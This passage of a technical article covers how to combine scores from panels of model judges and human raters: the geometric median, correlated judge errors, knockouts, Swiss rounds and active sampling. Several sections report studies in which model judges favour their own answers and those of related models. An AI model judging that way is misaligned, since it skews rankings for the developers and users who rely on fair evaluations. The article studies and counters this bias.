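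The organiser should therefore also exclude judges from rating their own outputs, and preferably those of related models. In the medical study, judges favoured answers from their own family about as much as they favoured their own, although the family comparison included each judge's ratings of its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that found family preference after adjusting for answer quality, and other research in which judges favoured models that merely behaved like them.

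The bias varies between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, that two weaker Claude models barely did, and that Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs too low. Llama and Mistral models showed no preference for their own model families. Even a modest bias can change the winner of a close contest. The gap of 0.02 between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as large as the measured self-preference.

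Each excluded judge needs a replacement for the median to keep its protection. If the judges come from three developers, as in DLawBench, the organiser can keep a reserve judge from a fourth.

The organiser can exclude only raters whose conflicts of interest are known. Assigning outputs to raters at random limits the influence of those whose conflicts are unknown. Suppose 10 raters in a pool of 100 secretly want one output to score badly, and the protocol takes the median of seven ratings. If raters choose what to rate, four of the ten can choose that output and push its median to the bottom of the scale. If the organiser draws the seven raters at random, the chance that at least four are hostile is about 0.16%. With 30 hostile raters in the pool, it rises to 12%. Random assignment therefore protects an output only if hostile raters are a small minority and raters cannot skip outputs until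 they reach the one they want.

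## Using a panel of model judges

Many evaluators have several model judges score each output and combine the scores, so that one judge's faults do not decide the ranking. The median of seven scores withstands three bad ones, whether the judges are models or people. But it fails when four judges are wrong about the same output, and model judges make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance.

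### One biased judge and the geometric median

Panels often average their judges' scores. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky work out how far biased judges can shift that average. Suppose judge *i* fails with probability *αᵢ*, and its scores average *μᵢ* when it fails. If the right score is *y* and the judges are otherwise unbiased, the mean of *N* judges is off by

(1/*N*) Σ *αᵢ*(*μᵢ* − *y*)

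on average. If an output deserves a 4 and one of three judges always returns a 0, the mean is too low by 4/3. Adding reliable judges dilutes the error. But if a third of the judges fail in this way, the error stays at 4/3 however large the panel is. As the mean's breakdown point of zero implies, the error has no upper limit if judges can return numbers far outside the scale, but software can easily reject those.

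Judges often score several criteria at once, such as accuracy and clarity. An evaluator could take the median of each criterion separately. Acharya and colleagues instead treat each judge's scores as a point *xᵢ*, with one coordinate per criterion, and use the *geometric median*. This is the point *z* with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points:

minimise Σ ‖*z* − *xᵢ*‖.

With one criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With more, Weiszfeld's method finds it, starting from the mean of the judges' scores. Each step weights every judge by 1 divided by the distance between that judge's scores and the current point, then moves to the weighted average. The steps repeat until the point stops moving.

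Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 on each of two criteria, on a scale from 0 to 5. One judge gives it 2 and 2, another gives it 3 and 3, and a third, which has failed, gives it 0 and 5.

| Method | First criterion | Second criterion | Distance from the right scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.18 |
| Median of each criterion | 2 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | 2.21 | 2.79 | 0.41 |

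A 0 or a 5 is a possible score on either criterion, but the failed judge's combination of the two is far from both of the other judges' points. The first step of Weiszfeld's method therefore gives the failed judge the smallest weight and moves the result from the mean to 1.94 and 3.06. Calculating the median of each criterion separately doesn't account for the combination, and the result is the first judge's 2 and the second judge's 3, a pair of scores that neither judge gave.

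The geometric median's advantage depends on how the reliable judges differ. If one had given scores of 2 and 3 and the other 3 and 2, both methods would have returned 2 and 3. The geometric median does have a better worst case. If two of three judges are within a distance *r* of the right scores, the geometric median is within 1.15*r* of them, wherever the third judge's point lies. For separate medians, the limit is 1.41*r*. If two of the three judges fail, neither method's error has a limit.

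### How the geometric median performed

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight models on three benchmarks and combined them in panels of three. They then replaced up to 50% of the judges' ratings with faulty ones.

In one test, each score in a faulty rating was set at random to the top or bottom of the scale. With 30% of ratings faulty, a panel of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 4 when its ratings were combined with the geometric median, 19% lower than the error of about 1.45 with the mean. A single model 18 times the size of the whole panel had an error of 1.55, but 30% of its ratings were faulty too, so the result does not show that a small panel is more accurate than a large judge that works normally.

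The geometric median improved most on the mean when faulty scores were far outside the scale. With 40% of ratings faulty in this way, the mean's error reached about 4,951 and the geometric median's was 9.2, which is still useless on a five-point scale. At that rate, at least two of the three judges fail on 35% of outputs, and no median can withstand a faulty majority. When faulty ratings were all zeros or the reverse of the correct scores, the two methods differed little.

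As a control, Acharya and colleagues replaced ratings with the right scores plus ordinary random noise. Averaging then did slightly better than the geometric median, as expected when errors scatter evenly around the right score. When they added no faults, the geometric median's error was usually only about 1% higher than the mean's and at most 6.4% higher, a small loss of accuracy in exchange for protection against biased judges.

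Separate medians did about as well as the geometric median except when faulty scores jumped to random extremes. One benchmark had only a single score per answer, so the two methods were identical there. Natural failures were much rarer than the simulated ones. On average, software could not read 0.6% of replies on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the figure for the smallest model was 33%.

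### Strategic scores on several criteria

The geometric median is less suitable for raters who misreport on purpose. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) considers raters who want the result to be as close as possible to their own scores. It shows that a colluding minority cannot move the geometric median wherever it likes, but a single rater can still gain by misreporting.

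*Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) explains that moving a report directly away from the geometric median leaves the result unchanged. Each rater pulls on the result with the same force, however far away their report is. But a rater can change the direction of the pull by exaggerating one criterion more than another. In an example with three raters, one who reports honestly ends up about 15% further from their ideal result than they would with the best false report. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in other cases this disadvantage can be arbitrarily large.

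They also prove that the possible gain is limited when there are many raters whose opinions follow a smooth distribution. The limit is looser if raters disagree much more about some criteria than others. The proof assumes at least five criteria and a large number of raters, so it doesn't cover a panel of three.

Taking the median of each criterion separately is strategyproof for individual raters, though groups can still gain by coordinating. It is therefore safer when raters have a stake in the scores, while the geometric median suits judges that fail by accident. When scores must sum to a fixed total, separate medians can break that total. If three raters each assign a whole budget to a different item, every median is zero, whereas the geometric median gives each item a third.

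### The effective number of judges

The simulated faults in *RoPoLL* affected each judge independently, but real judges tend to fail on the same outputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the tasks had 100 human labels per question, and a judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with the human majority. On the first task, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 across all pairs.

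If *n* judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation *ρ*, their average error has variance

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*.

For *m* independent judges the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of judges*:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6 at the same correlation. Five judges provided 90% of what all nine did.

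To estimate how accurate independent judges would be, Kohli simulated votes with each judge's own error rates, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

| Task | Effective judges | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same question, other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
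| Which explanation is likelier? (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two answers is better? (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three tasks with many human labels, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of what independent judges would ideally achieve. Some questions were ambiguous enough that the human majority's answer may not be the only right one. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

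These results show why a median offers less protection than its breakdown point suggests. With nine judges, it withstands four bad verdicts. In the two-option task about explanations, five or more judges were wrong on 11.3% of questions, about three times the 3.7% expected if errors were independent. The median's guarantee doesn't apply to those questions, because most of the verdicts are bad. Even unanimity is weak evidence, since 9.1% of unanimous verdicts on the first task were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent.

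Acharya and colleagues found the same problem in their data, where three judges counted as about 1.5. Their accuracy guarantee for correlated judges holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(*β*²*m*), where *β* is a safety margin that must be below one half. This bound is positive only if *m* is more than four, so it is too weak to guarantee anything for the panels they tested.

The effective number depends on what evaluators want to measure. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges counted as about two when each verdict was simply right or wrong. When the aim was to match the split in human opinion, the same judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. The effective number also does not predict a panel's accuracy. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts for labelling products counted as 2.6 judges, yet the panel was more accurate than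 any one of them.

Stronger models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth as much as 1.41 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how difficult each pair was for weaker models barely changed the correlation.

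Treating correlated votes as independent can also make a small lead look conclusive. In one set of tests with ten open-weight judges, 28% of samples showed a statistically significant difference between two systems only when Hossain and colleagues counted every vote as independent.

### Judges that favour their own family

Judges can also share a bias toward particular candidates. Hiding authors' names, covered in the previous section, does little to stop models favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* measured this preference by having eight current models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. All eight favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The preference ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was similar without a scoring guide (1.26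 places) and lower in conversations with simulated patients (about 0.6).

If GPT-5.6 Sol is one of three judges whose ranks are averaged, its preference for its own answers would lift them by almost one place. Five of the eight models had average ranks within 1.25 places of one another, so a shift of that size could easily change their order.

Looking only at how highly each model ranked its own answers would have missed some of the bias. The two Qwen models ranked their own answers above only 19% and 30% of the competing answers. But those answers were the weakest of all, and the other judges ranked them even lower than the Qwen models did.

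Barring judges from rating their own outputs does not stop them from favoring related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges from four open-weight families compared answers from each family, and no judge rated its own output. The paper compared how different judges treated the same family's answers and found a bias of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families, including 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Adjusting for human opinions of the answers did not reduce the bias. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others instead mixes bias with answer quality. By that measure, Qwen, which wrote the best answers, appeared biased by 16 points, and Yi, which wrote the worst, by almost nothing.

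One explanation for this preference is familiarity. The text of related models was about twice as predictable to the judges, token by token, and adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. In 18.5% of pairwise comparisons, the panel's result differed from that of a panel with equal numbers of judges from each family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in every model it tested that handles images as well as text.

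### Choosing different kinds of judges

Evidence is mixed on whether recruiting judges from different developers makes their errors more independent. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding another family provided more information than adding another prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. Choosing the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing families does not make errors independent if the judges share a prompt. Using judges from different developers is still worthwhile to counter family preference, even if it adds little independence.

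Mixing strong and weak models does more to make the judges independent. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on RewardBench and on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark.

| Panel | Effective judges, RewardBench | Majority correct | Effective judges, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
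| These three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 90.0% | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| All eleven models | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The mixed panel had the highest effective number on both benchmarks, but three strong models were more accurate on RewardBench. Independence helps only if the additional judges are also reasonably accurate. The differences of two or three points between the better panels are small for samples of this size.

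An evaluator with labelled examples can choose a panel for both accuracy and varied errors. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven judges that were most accurate individually and replaced at most two. This raised the panel's effective size, measured by how varied the judges' errors were, by 25% to 56%, and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, but their errors overlapped heavily with those of the others.

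A judge with a different design can still repeat the other judges' errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the mistakes Jev was most confident about, across seven sets of graded texts, three ordinary model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. For a second model of this type, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

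Adding a rater with other information is more promising. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking factual claims against evidence when a panel approves them but its agreement looks unreliable. A source document can expose an invented figure that every judge found plausible. People also bring more varied judgement. Kohli estimated, from random draws of the human answers, that ten human labels per question were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

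### Using human labels as an anchor

An evaluator needs some trusted answers to find out whether judges share errors. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges settled after about 200 labelled questions. The labelled set should resemble the outputs the panel will judge, since the correlation between judges' errors varies between tasks.

Without such labels, agreement between judges can be misleading. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), model judges predicted which version of a product would do better in a real experiment. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the actual results. An evaluator should therefore check whether the judges agree much more with one another than with the trusted answers. If they do, their consensus may only reflect what they have in common.

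Human labels are less useful for designing elaborate voting rules. Kohli used the correct answers to give more accurate judges more weight, and tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates without the answers. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples per dataset to choose between majority voting and three more complicated rules. The procedure chose majority voting on all eight factual datasets.

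The labels can also correct a judge's average error, but the human work this saves is limited. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model under test, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is a serious limit for a leaderboard of the newest models, where the candidates may be as good as any available judge.

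### Keeping verdicts separate

Letting judges discuss a case usually makes the result worse. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, had three small models judge separately whether answers were correct, then criticise and revise those verdicts for up to five rounds. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration they tested. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that debates often hurt, although panels usually helped.

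Keeping ballots sealed stops one judge's confident mistake from spreading through the panel, but it can't remove mistakes that the judges already share. Asking judges to reason before they answer doesn't remove them either, and in Kohli's test it raised the correlation between errors from 0.391 to 0.456.

### One strong judge or several

For accuracy alone, one strong judge is often enough. The best judge beat Kohli's panel on three of four tasks and matched it on the fourth. Laddha and colleagues found that a majority vote of three small models was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single model. Rao and Callison-Burch found that no panel using the median was significantly more accurate than its best member. *SynthAVE* is the exception among these results.

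It is hard to know which judge is best without human labels. In Kohli's tests, Qwen3-32B was the best judge on one set of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on another. An evaluator without labels can't assume that the newest or largest model will do best.

A single judge is also risky when its developer has a model in the ranking, because nothing offsets the judge's bias toward related models. Taking the median score from three judges with unrelated developers can offset that bias, provided the other two don't share it. If no candidate is related to the strongest judge and a labelled sample confirms that judge's accuracy, the money for extra judges is probably better spent on human ratings.

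## Comparing many candidates at an affordable cost

Human ratings are expensive and every call to a model judge costs money, so an evaluator with many candidates has to choose which judgements to pay for. If seven raters each score 64 outputs once, they make 448 judgements. The 64 outputs form 2,016 pairs, so if each rater compares every pair in both orders, they make 28,224. The table counts each pair in both orders.

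| Method | Work per rater | Judgements from seven raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every output | 64 scores | 448 | Rough order with many ties |
| Compare all pairs | 2,016 pairs | 28,224 | Full order |
| Merge sort | At most 321 pairs | At most 4,494 | Full order, if no verdict is wrong |
| Six Swiss rounds | 192 pairs | 2,688 | Approximate order |
| Knockout | 63 pairs | 882 | A winner |
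| Fixed reference | 63 pairs | 882 | Order by results against one output |
| Scores, then pairs among the best eight | 64 scores and 28 pairs | 840 | Rough order, with a closer look at the top |

Merge sort joins single outputs into sorted pairs, the pairs into sorted fours, and so on. Joining two sorted lists of *m* outputs takes at most 2*m* − 1 comparisons, so sorting 64 outputs takes at most 321. No other method of sorting by pairwise comparison can do much better in the worst case. There are 64! possible orders, and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of those that remain, so sorting takes at least log₂(64!) comparisons, or 296 after rounding up. A knockout, which finds only the winner, takes 63 because every other output has to lose once.

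Sorting reduces the number of comparisons by inferring some results from earlier ones. If A beat B and B beat C, merge sort ranks A above C without comparing them. A wrong verdict or a cycle can therefore put several outputs in the wrong place.

### How many votes a small lead takes

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the share of wins in a sample can be from the true win rate. With *n* independent votes, the chance that it is off by *t* or more is at most 2 exp(−2*nt*²). Setting this chance to 5% gives

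*n* = ln(40) / (2*t*²) ≈ 1.84 / *t*².

| Win rate to tell from 50% | Lead in Elo points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 47 |
| 60% | 70 | 185 |
| 58% | 56 | 290 |
| 55% | 35 | 740 |
| 51% | 7 | 18,400 |

The last row matches the gap between the top two models on Arena's text board in November 2026. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but even under the usual normal approximation, a test with 290 votes would detect a true win rate of 58% only about four times in five.

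Seven raters can't supply 290 votes on one pair of outputs. If each vote has a 58% chance of favouring the better output, the majority of seven is right 67% of the time, rising to 87% if each vote has a 70% chance. An evaluator comparing models can collect more votes by using more prompts. With seven raters, 42 prompts give 294 votes. But if the raters are model judges with errors as correlated as those Kohli measured, seven votes provide only about as much information as two independent ones, and the same precision takes about 140 prompts.

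### Knockouts and sorting with unreliable votes

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, worked out how much unreliable verdicts add to the cost. They assume that each comparison is independently right with at least some fixed probability above one half. To succeed with a chance of error of at most *Q*, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to

- *N* log(1/*Q*) to find the best of *N* candidates
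- *N* log(*N*/*Q*) to sort all of them.

One approach is to repeat every comparison until its chance of error is at most *Q*/*N*, which makes the number of repetitions grow with log *N*. Sorting requires this growth, but finding the best candidate does not, because mistakes among weak candidates don't matter and later rounds of a knockout have fewer matches. Feige and colleagues describe a knockout with one comparison per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on.

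The next table applies this schedule and three simpler ones to 64 candidates. It assumes that the best candidate has the same chance of winning each vote against every opponent.

| Votes per match | Total votes | Best candidate wins, at 90% per vote | Best candidate wins, at 58% per vote | False votes certain to eliminate it in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every round | 63 | 53% | 4% | 1 |
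| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, then 11 | 177 | 86% | 8% | 1 |
| 3 in every round | 189 | 84% | 6% | 2 |
| 7 in every round | 441 | 98% | 9% | 4 |

The growing schedule is efficient when errors are random but a poor choice when raters may be dishonest. One false vote in the first round is enough to eliminate the best candidate, and the extra votes in later rounds come too late to help. Having all seven raters vote on every match is safer, though one false vote can still turn a 4–3 win into a defeat. Eliminating candidates only after two defeats lets them survive one such loss and takes at most 127 matches, or 889 votes.

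The column for 58% shows that a knockout is a bad way to choose among close rivals. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, explain the cost in terms of information. If a verdict is wrong with probability *p*, it provides 1 − *H*(*p*) bits, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A verdict that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one that is right 58% of the time provides 0.019, so a task with 58% accuracy takes roughly 29 times as many votes. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a more exact formula for long lists. For 64 candidates at 58% accuracy, it gives about 26,000 votes, nearly as many as comparing all pairs in both orders. Real lists need fewer votes because most pairs are far enough apart that verdicts on them are right more than 58% of the time.

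Zhu and colleagues also show that finding the best of *K* candidates takes a number of votes that grows with *K*² if the evaluator fixes every comparison in advance, but with *K* if each comparison can depend on earlier results.

Repeating a comparison does not help when raters cannot perceive the difference. *Sorting and selection with imprecise comparisons* (2015) proves that comparing all pairs is then the most accurate method, but that 4*n*^(3/2) comparisons can give the same guarantee for *n* candidates. For 64 candidates, this is 2,048 comparisons, slightly more than the 2,016 needed to compare every pair. For the 427 models on Arena's text board, it would be about 35,000 instead of 91,000.

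### Scores first, then comparisons

An evaluator can use scores to find the strongest outputs and save the comparisons for them:

1. All seven raters score all 64 outputs, and the evaluator ranks the outputs by median. This takes 448 judgements.
2. The raters compare the best eight in pairs, in both orders. This takes 28 × 7 × 2 = 392.

The total is 840, or 3% of what comparing everything would require. If the raters are people, half can see each pair in one order and half in the other, which lowers the total to 644.

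This is enough to identify a clear winner but not to separate close rivals. Each finalist gets 98 verdicts, but a rater's verdicts on the same pair in both orders are hardly independent. If we count them as 49 votes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 19 percentage points. An evaluator ranking models could run the second stage on 42 prompts, giving each pair of finalists 294 votes in each order. That takes 16,464 judgements, whereas comparing all 64 models on those prompts would take almost 1.2 million.

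Ties in the first stage can increase the number of judgements needed. With *k* finalists, the second stage takes 7*k*(*k* − 1) judgements. If 13 outputs share the top median and all go through, the second stage takes 1,092 judgements, bringing the total for both stages to 1,540. If grades were as generous as in Dery's classrooms, about 20 of the 64 outputs would share the top median, and the total would be 3,108.

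There are two ways to reduce the number of comparisons. The evaluator can cut the 13 outputs to eight with a tie-break such as the usual judgment, which needs no new ratings, but one exaggerated score may decide which outputs get through. Or raters can compare only the outputs to which they gave the same score. If this reduced comparisons as much as it did in Dery's app, the 1,092 comparisons would fall to between 250 and 415. This method suits people better than model judges, whose scores and comparisons often conflict.

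A rater may also try to keep a strong rival out of the second stage by giving it a low score. This is harder if more outputs advance than the ranking needs, for example eight when only the top three matter. It is probably best to admit every tied output up to a published maximum, and to use the tie-break only when admitting them all would exceed that maximum.

### Raters who each see only some candidates

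Scoring 64 long outputs is a lot of work for one person. The evaluator could instead recruit 28 raters to score 16 outputs each, which still gives 448 scores, or seven per output. But an output's median score then depends on whether it happened to get harsh or lenient raters.

Suppose all the raters agree that P is better than Q, Q than R, and R than S. Half of them are harsh and see only P, Q and R. The other half are lenient and see only Q, R and S.

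| Output | Harsh raters' score | Lenient raters' score | Median | Mean | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | – | 3 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Q | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| R | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| S | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | −0.25 |

By median, the worst output ties for first place. By mean, Q comes first.

The adjusted scores come from *Mehestan*, a method that Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, developed for platforms with far more items than anyone can rate. One of them works with Tournesol, a project in which volunteers judge which online videos deserve to be recommended. Mehestan has four steps:

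1. Stretch each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1. Both groups in the example then use 1, ½ and 0.
2. Find outputs that two raters both scored, compare the gaps they left between them, and rescale each rater by the average ratio. The gap between Q and R is ½ for both groups, so nothing changes.
3. Shift each rater by their average difference from the others on shared outputs. Lenient raters are ½ higher on Q and R, so harsh raters move up by ¼ and lenient raters move down by ¼.
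4. Combine the adjusted scores for each output with a median that limits every rater's influence.

The table shows the scores after the third step, assuming enough raters that the limits on influence have no effect. The median in the fourth step is the value *z* that minimises

*z*²/(2*L*) + Σ |*z* − *xᵢ*|,

where the *xᵢ* are the adjusted scores. The first term pulls the result toward zero, so no rater can move it by more than *L*. An ordinary median has no such limit, which matters most for outputs with only one or two ratings.

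The protection requires many raters. With *L* at 0.1, seven raters who all give an output a high score can raise it only to 0.7. Allouah and colleagues prove that the full method recovers an opinion everyone shares if any two raters have scored at least two of the same outputs differently, and each output has more than

(8/*L*) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

ratings. For five evenly spaced quality levels and an *L* of 0.1, that is 1,280 ratings per output. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee is clearly meant for an open platform, not a small panel.

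Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan in simulations with 150 raters and 300 items. It recovered the true scores when raters had enough items in common, but the ordinary median did not. When raters had very few items in common, stretching each rater's scores and taking the median worked better than Mehestan. Limiting each rater's influence reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and helped considerably when some raters submitted random scores. The honest raters in these simulations differed only in how they used the scale, and the paper leaves strategic rating to future work.

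A small panel can use a simpler version of the same idea. If the evaluator assigns 16 of 64 outputs to each rater at random, any two raters will have four in common on average, so the evaluator can estimate how harsh or lenient each rater is. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because they don't need a common scale.

### Fixed references and Swiss rounds

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard save comparisons by testing every model against one reference model. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the reference on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts. Each reference took 16,500 comparisons per judge, versus 173,250 for all pairs of models.

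The strongest and weakest models made the worst references. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from all pairs, compared with 0.82 for the ranking based on o3, the strongest model. o3 beat every other model on about two thirds of the prompts, so comparing the others with o3 on those prompts gave little information about how they differed from each other. The choice of reference affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge.

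Even with a good reference, many comparisons don't help rank two models because both get the same verdict against it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 617 prompts on which the verdicts differ to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% win rate. Since the two models got the same verdict 39% to 55% of the time, the benchmark would need between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts, but it has only 750. The researchers recommend testing possible references on a small sample, and ten prompts were enough to identify the worst ones. For a comparison of leading models, the reference should be about as strong as they are.

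A ranking based on one reference model also depends on how the judge treats that model. When *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* used each of 20 models as the reference in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking.

*Swiss rounds*, a format from chess, match each candidate against more than one opponent. Each round pairs candidates with similar records, and none are eliminated. *HumorRank* (2026) used this format to rank nine models by their jokes and measured how well the rankings from two model judges agreed.

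| Schedule | Pairs per prompt | Correlation between the two judges' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | 0.889 |
| Three Swiss stages | 12 | 0.861 |
| Two Swiss stages | 8 | 0.806 |

Using a third of the comparisons gave almost the same agreement, but the shortest schedule made the rankings unstable. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models on therapy conversations, found that four Swiss rounds produced nearly the same ranking as comparing all pairs, at about half the cost.

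The same approach reduces the number of comparisons needed to add a model to an existing ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* matches each new model with opponents near its estimated strength, so a new model on a board of 64 needs about six opponents instead of 63. The resulting rankings agreed with Arena almost as well as rankings based on all pairs. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) also places each new model roughly, then refines its position. Its rankings of 66 models had a correlation of up to 97% with human judgements.

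A false vote does less harm in a Swiss tournament than in a knockout, because a candidate that loses unfairly meets weaker opponents next and can recover. It may not recover fully in only six matches, so each match should cover many prompts to keep any single vote from deciding it.

### Choosing each comparison from earlier results

*Active sampling* uses the votes so far to choose the next comparison. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026) applied it to ranking documents with a language model. When the number of comparisons was tightly limited, focusing on documents whose order was still uncertain ranked the top results better than sorting, which treats all comparisons as equally informative.

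*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows why leaderboards need such methods. In October 2026, the votes on Arena's mathematics board were so inconclusive that its top model could have ranked anywhere from first to 29th.

One test of active sampling used ten models and 10,000 votes. The votes came from a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) instead of people. When the software drew pairs uniformly, the votes were enough to confirm the best model in 38% of trials. Concentrating on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%. Adding a model judge's verdicts on 30,000 other prompts raised it to 74%.

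The judge's verdicts need a correction, because the judge may be biased. For one pair of models and evenly drawn prompts, the estimated win rate is

λ × (judge's average on the extra prompts) + average of (human vote − λ × judge's verdict) on the prompts people voted on.

Suppose the judge gives a model a 60% win rate on the extra prompts and 57% on the prompts people voted on, where people give it 52%. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 60 + (52 − 57) = 55%. The method chooses λ from the data, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

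Active sampling also needs a correction, because it draws some pairs much more often than others. Sargent and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, as Arena does. They then tested intervals designed to contain the true gap between two models 90% of the time. When the software favoured the top five models, the intervals for the worst pair contained the true gap 88% of the time with this weighting and 40% without it. Intervals based only on the judge contained it 0% of the time for their worst pair.

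The software also drew one pair in ten at random, which gives a model some protection against early false votes. A model that falls out of the top five will still appear in about 200 of the 10,000 comparisons and can recover. With 64 models, it would appear in only about 31. But because of the weighting, a vote on a rarely drawn pair in this setup counts about 41 times as much as a vote on a pair from the top five, so a few false votes on rare pairs could do a lot of damage. An open leaderboard that uses active sampling therefore has another reason to limit skipping.

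A good judge reduces the number of random comparisons the evaluator needs, but it can't replace them. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of drawing a pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep the usual precision, because human votes are never fully predictable. In another simulation, where some models cost much more to run than others, a perfect judge reduced the evaluation's cost by 53%, a mediocre one by 14% and a useless one by 0.2%. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also accounts for prices when choosing comparisons, but it assumes that a Condorcet winner exists.

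Predictions can also save work on benchmarks with fixed questions. In *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) skip further tests of clearly weak models and predict missing scores from patterns in the others. They warn that relying on these predictions can lead to choosing the wrong model as the best, so they too correct the predictions with real results.

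How many times a model judge scores an output can also depend on the scores it has already given. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) divides a fixed number of calls among outputs, giving more to those whose scores vary more. If one output's scores have a variance of 1 and another's have a variance of 0.25, splitting 100 calls 80 to 20 makes the two averages equally precise.

Adaptive sampling, which uses earlier grades to choose which answers to grade next, can greatly reduce the number of judge calls, but the errors can be large if the statistical model is wrong. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimated how many of 100 answers a judge would reliably give the top grade. Adaptive sampling matched the accuracy of dividing calls evenly among the answers, with 81% to 88% fewer calls. With a less suitable statistical model, intervals meant to contain the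 right number 90% of the time did so in only 13% to 23% of runs. Adaptive sampling made this worse by concentrating on the uncertain answers, which the statistical model handled badly.

### Arena's AutoEval

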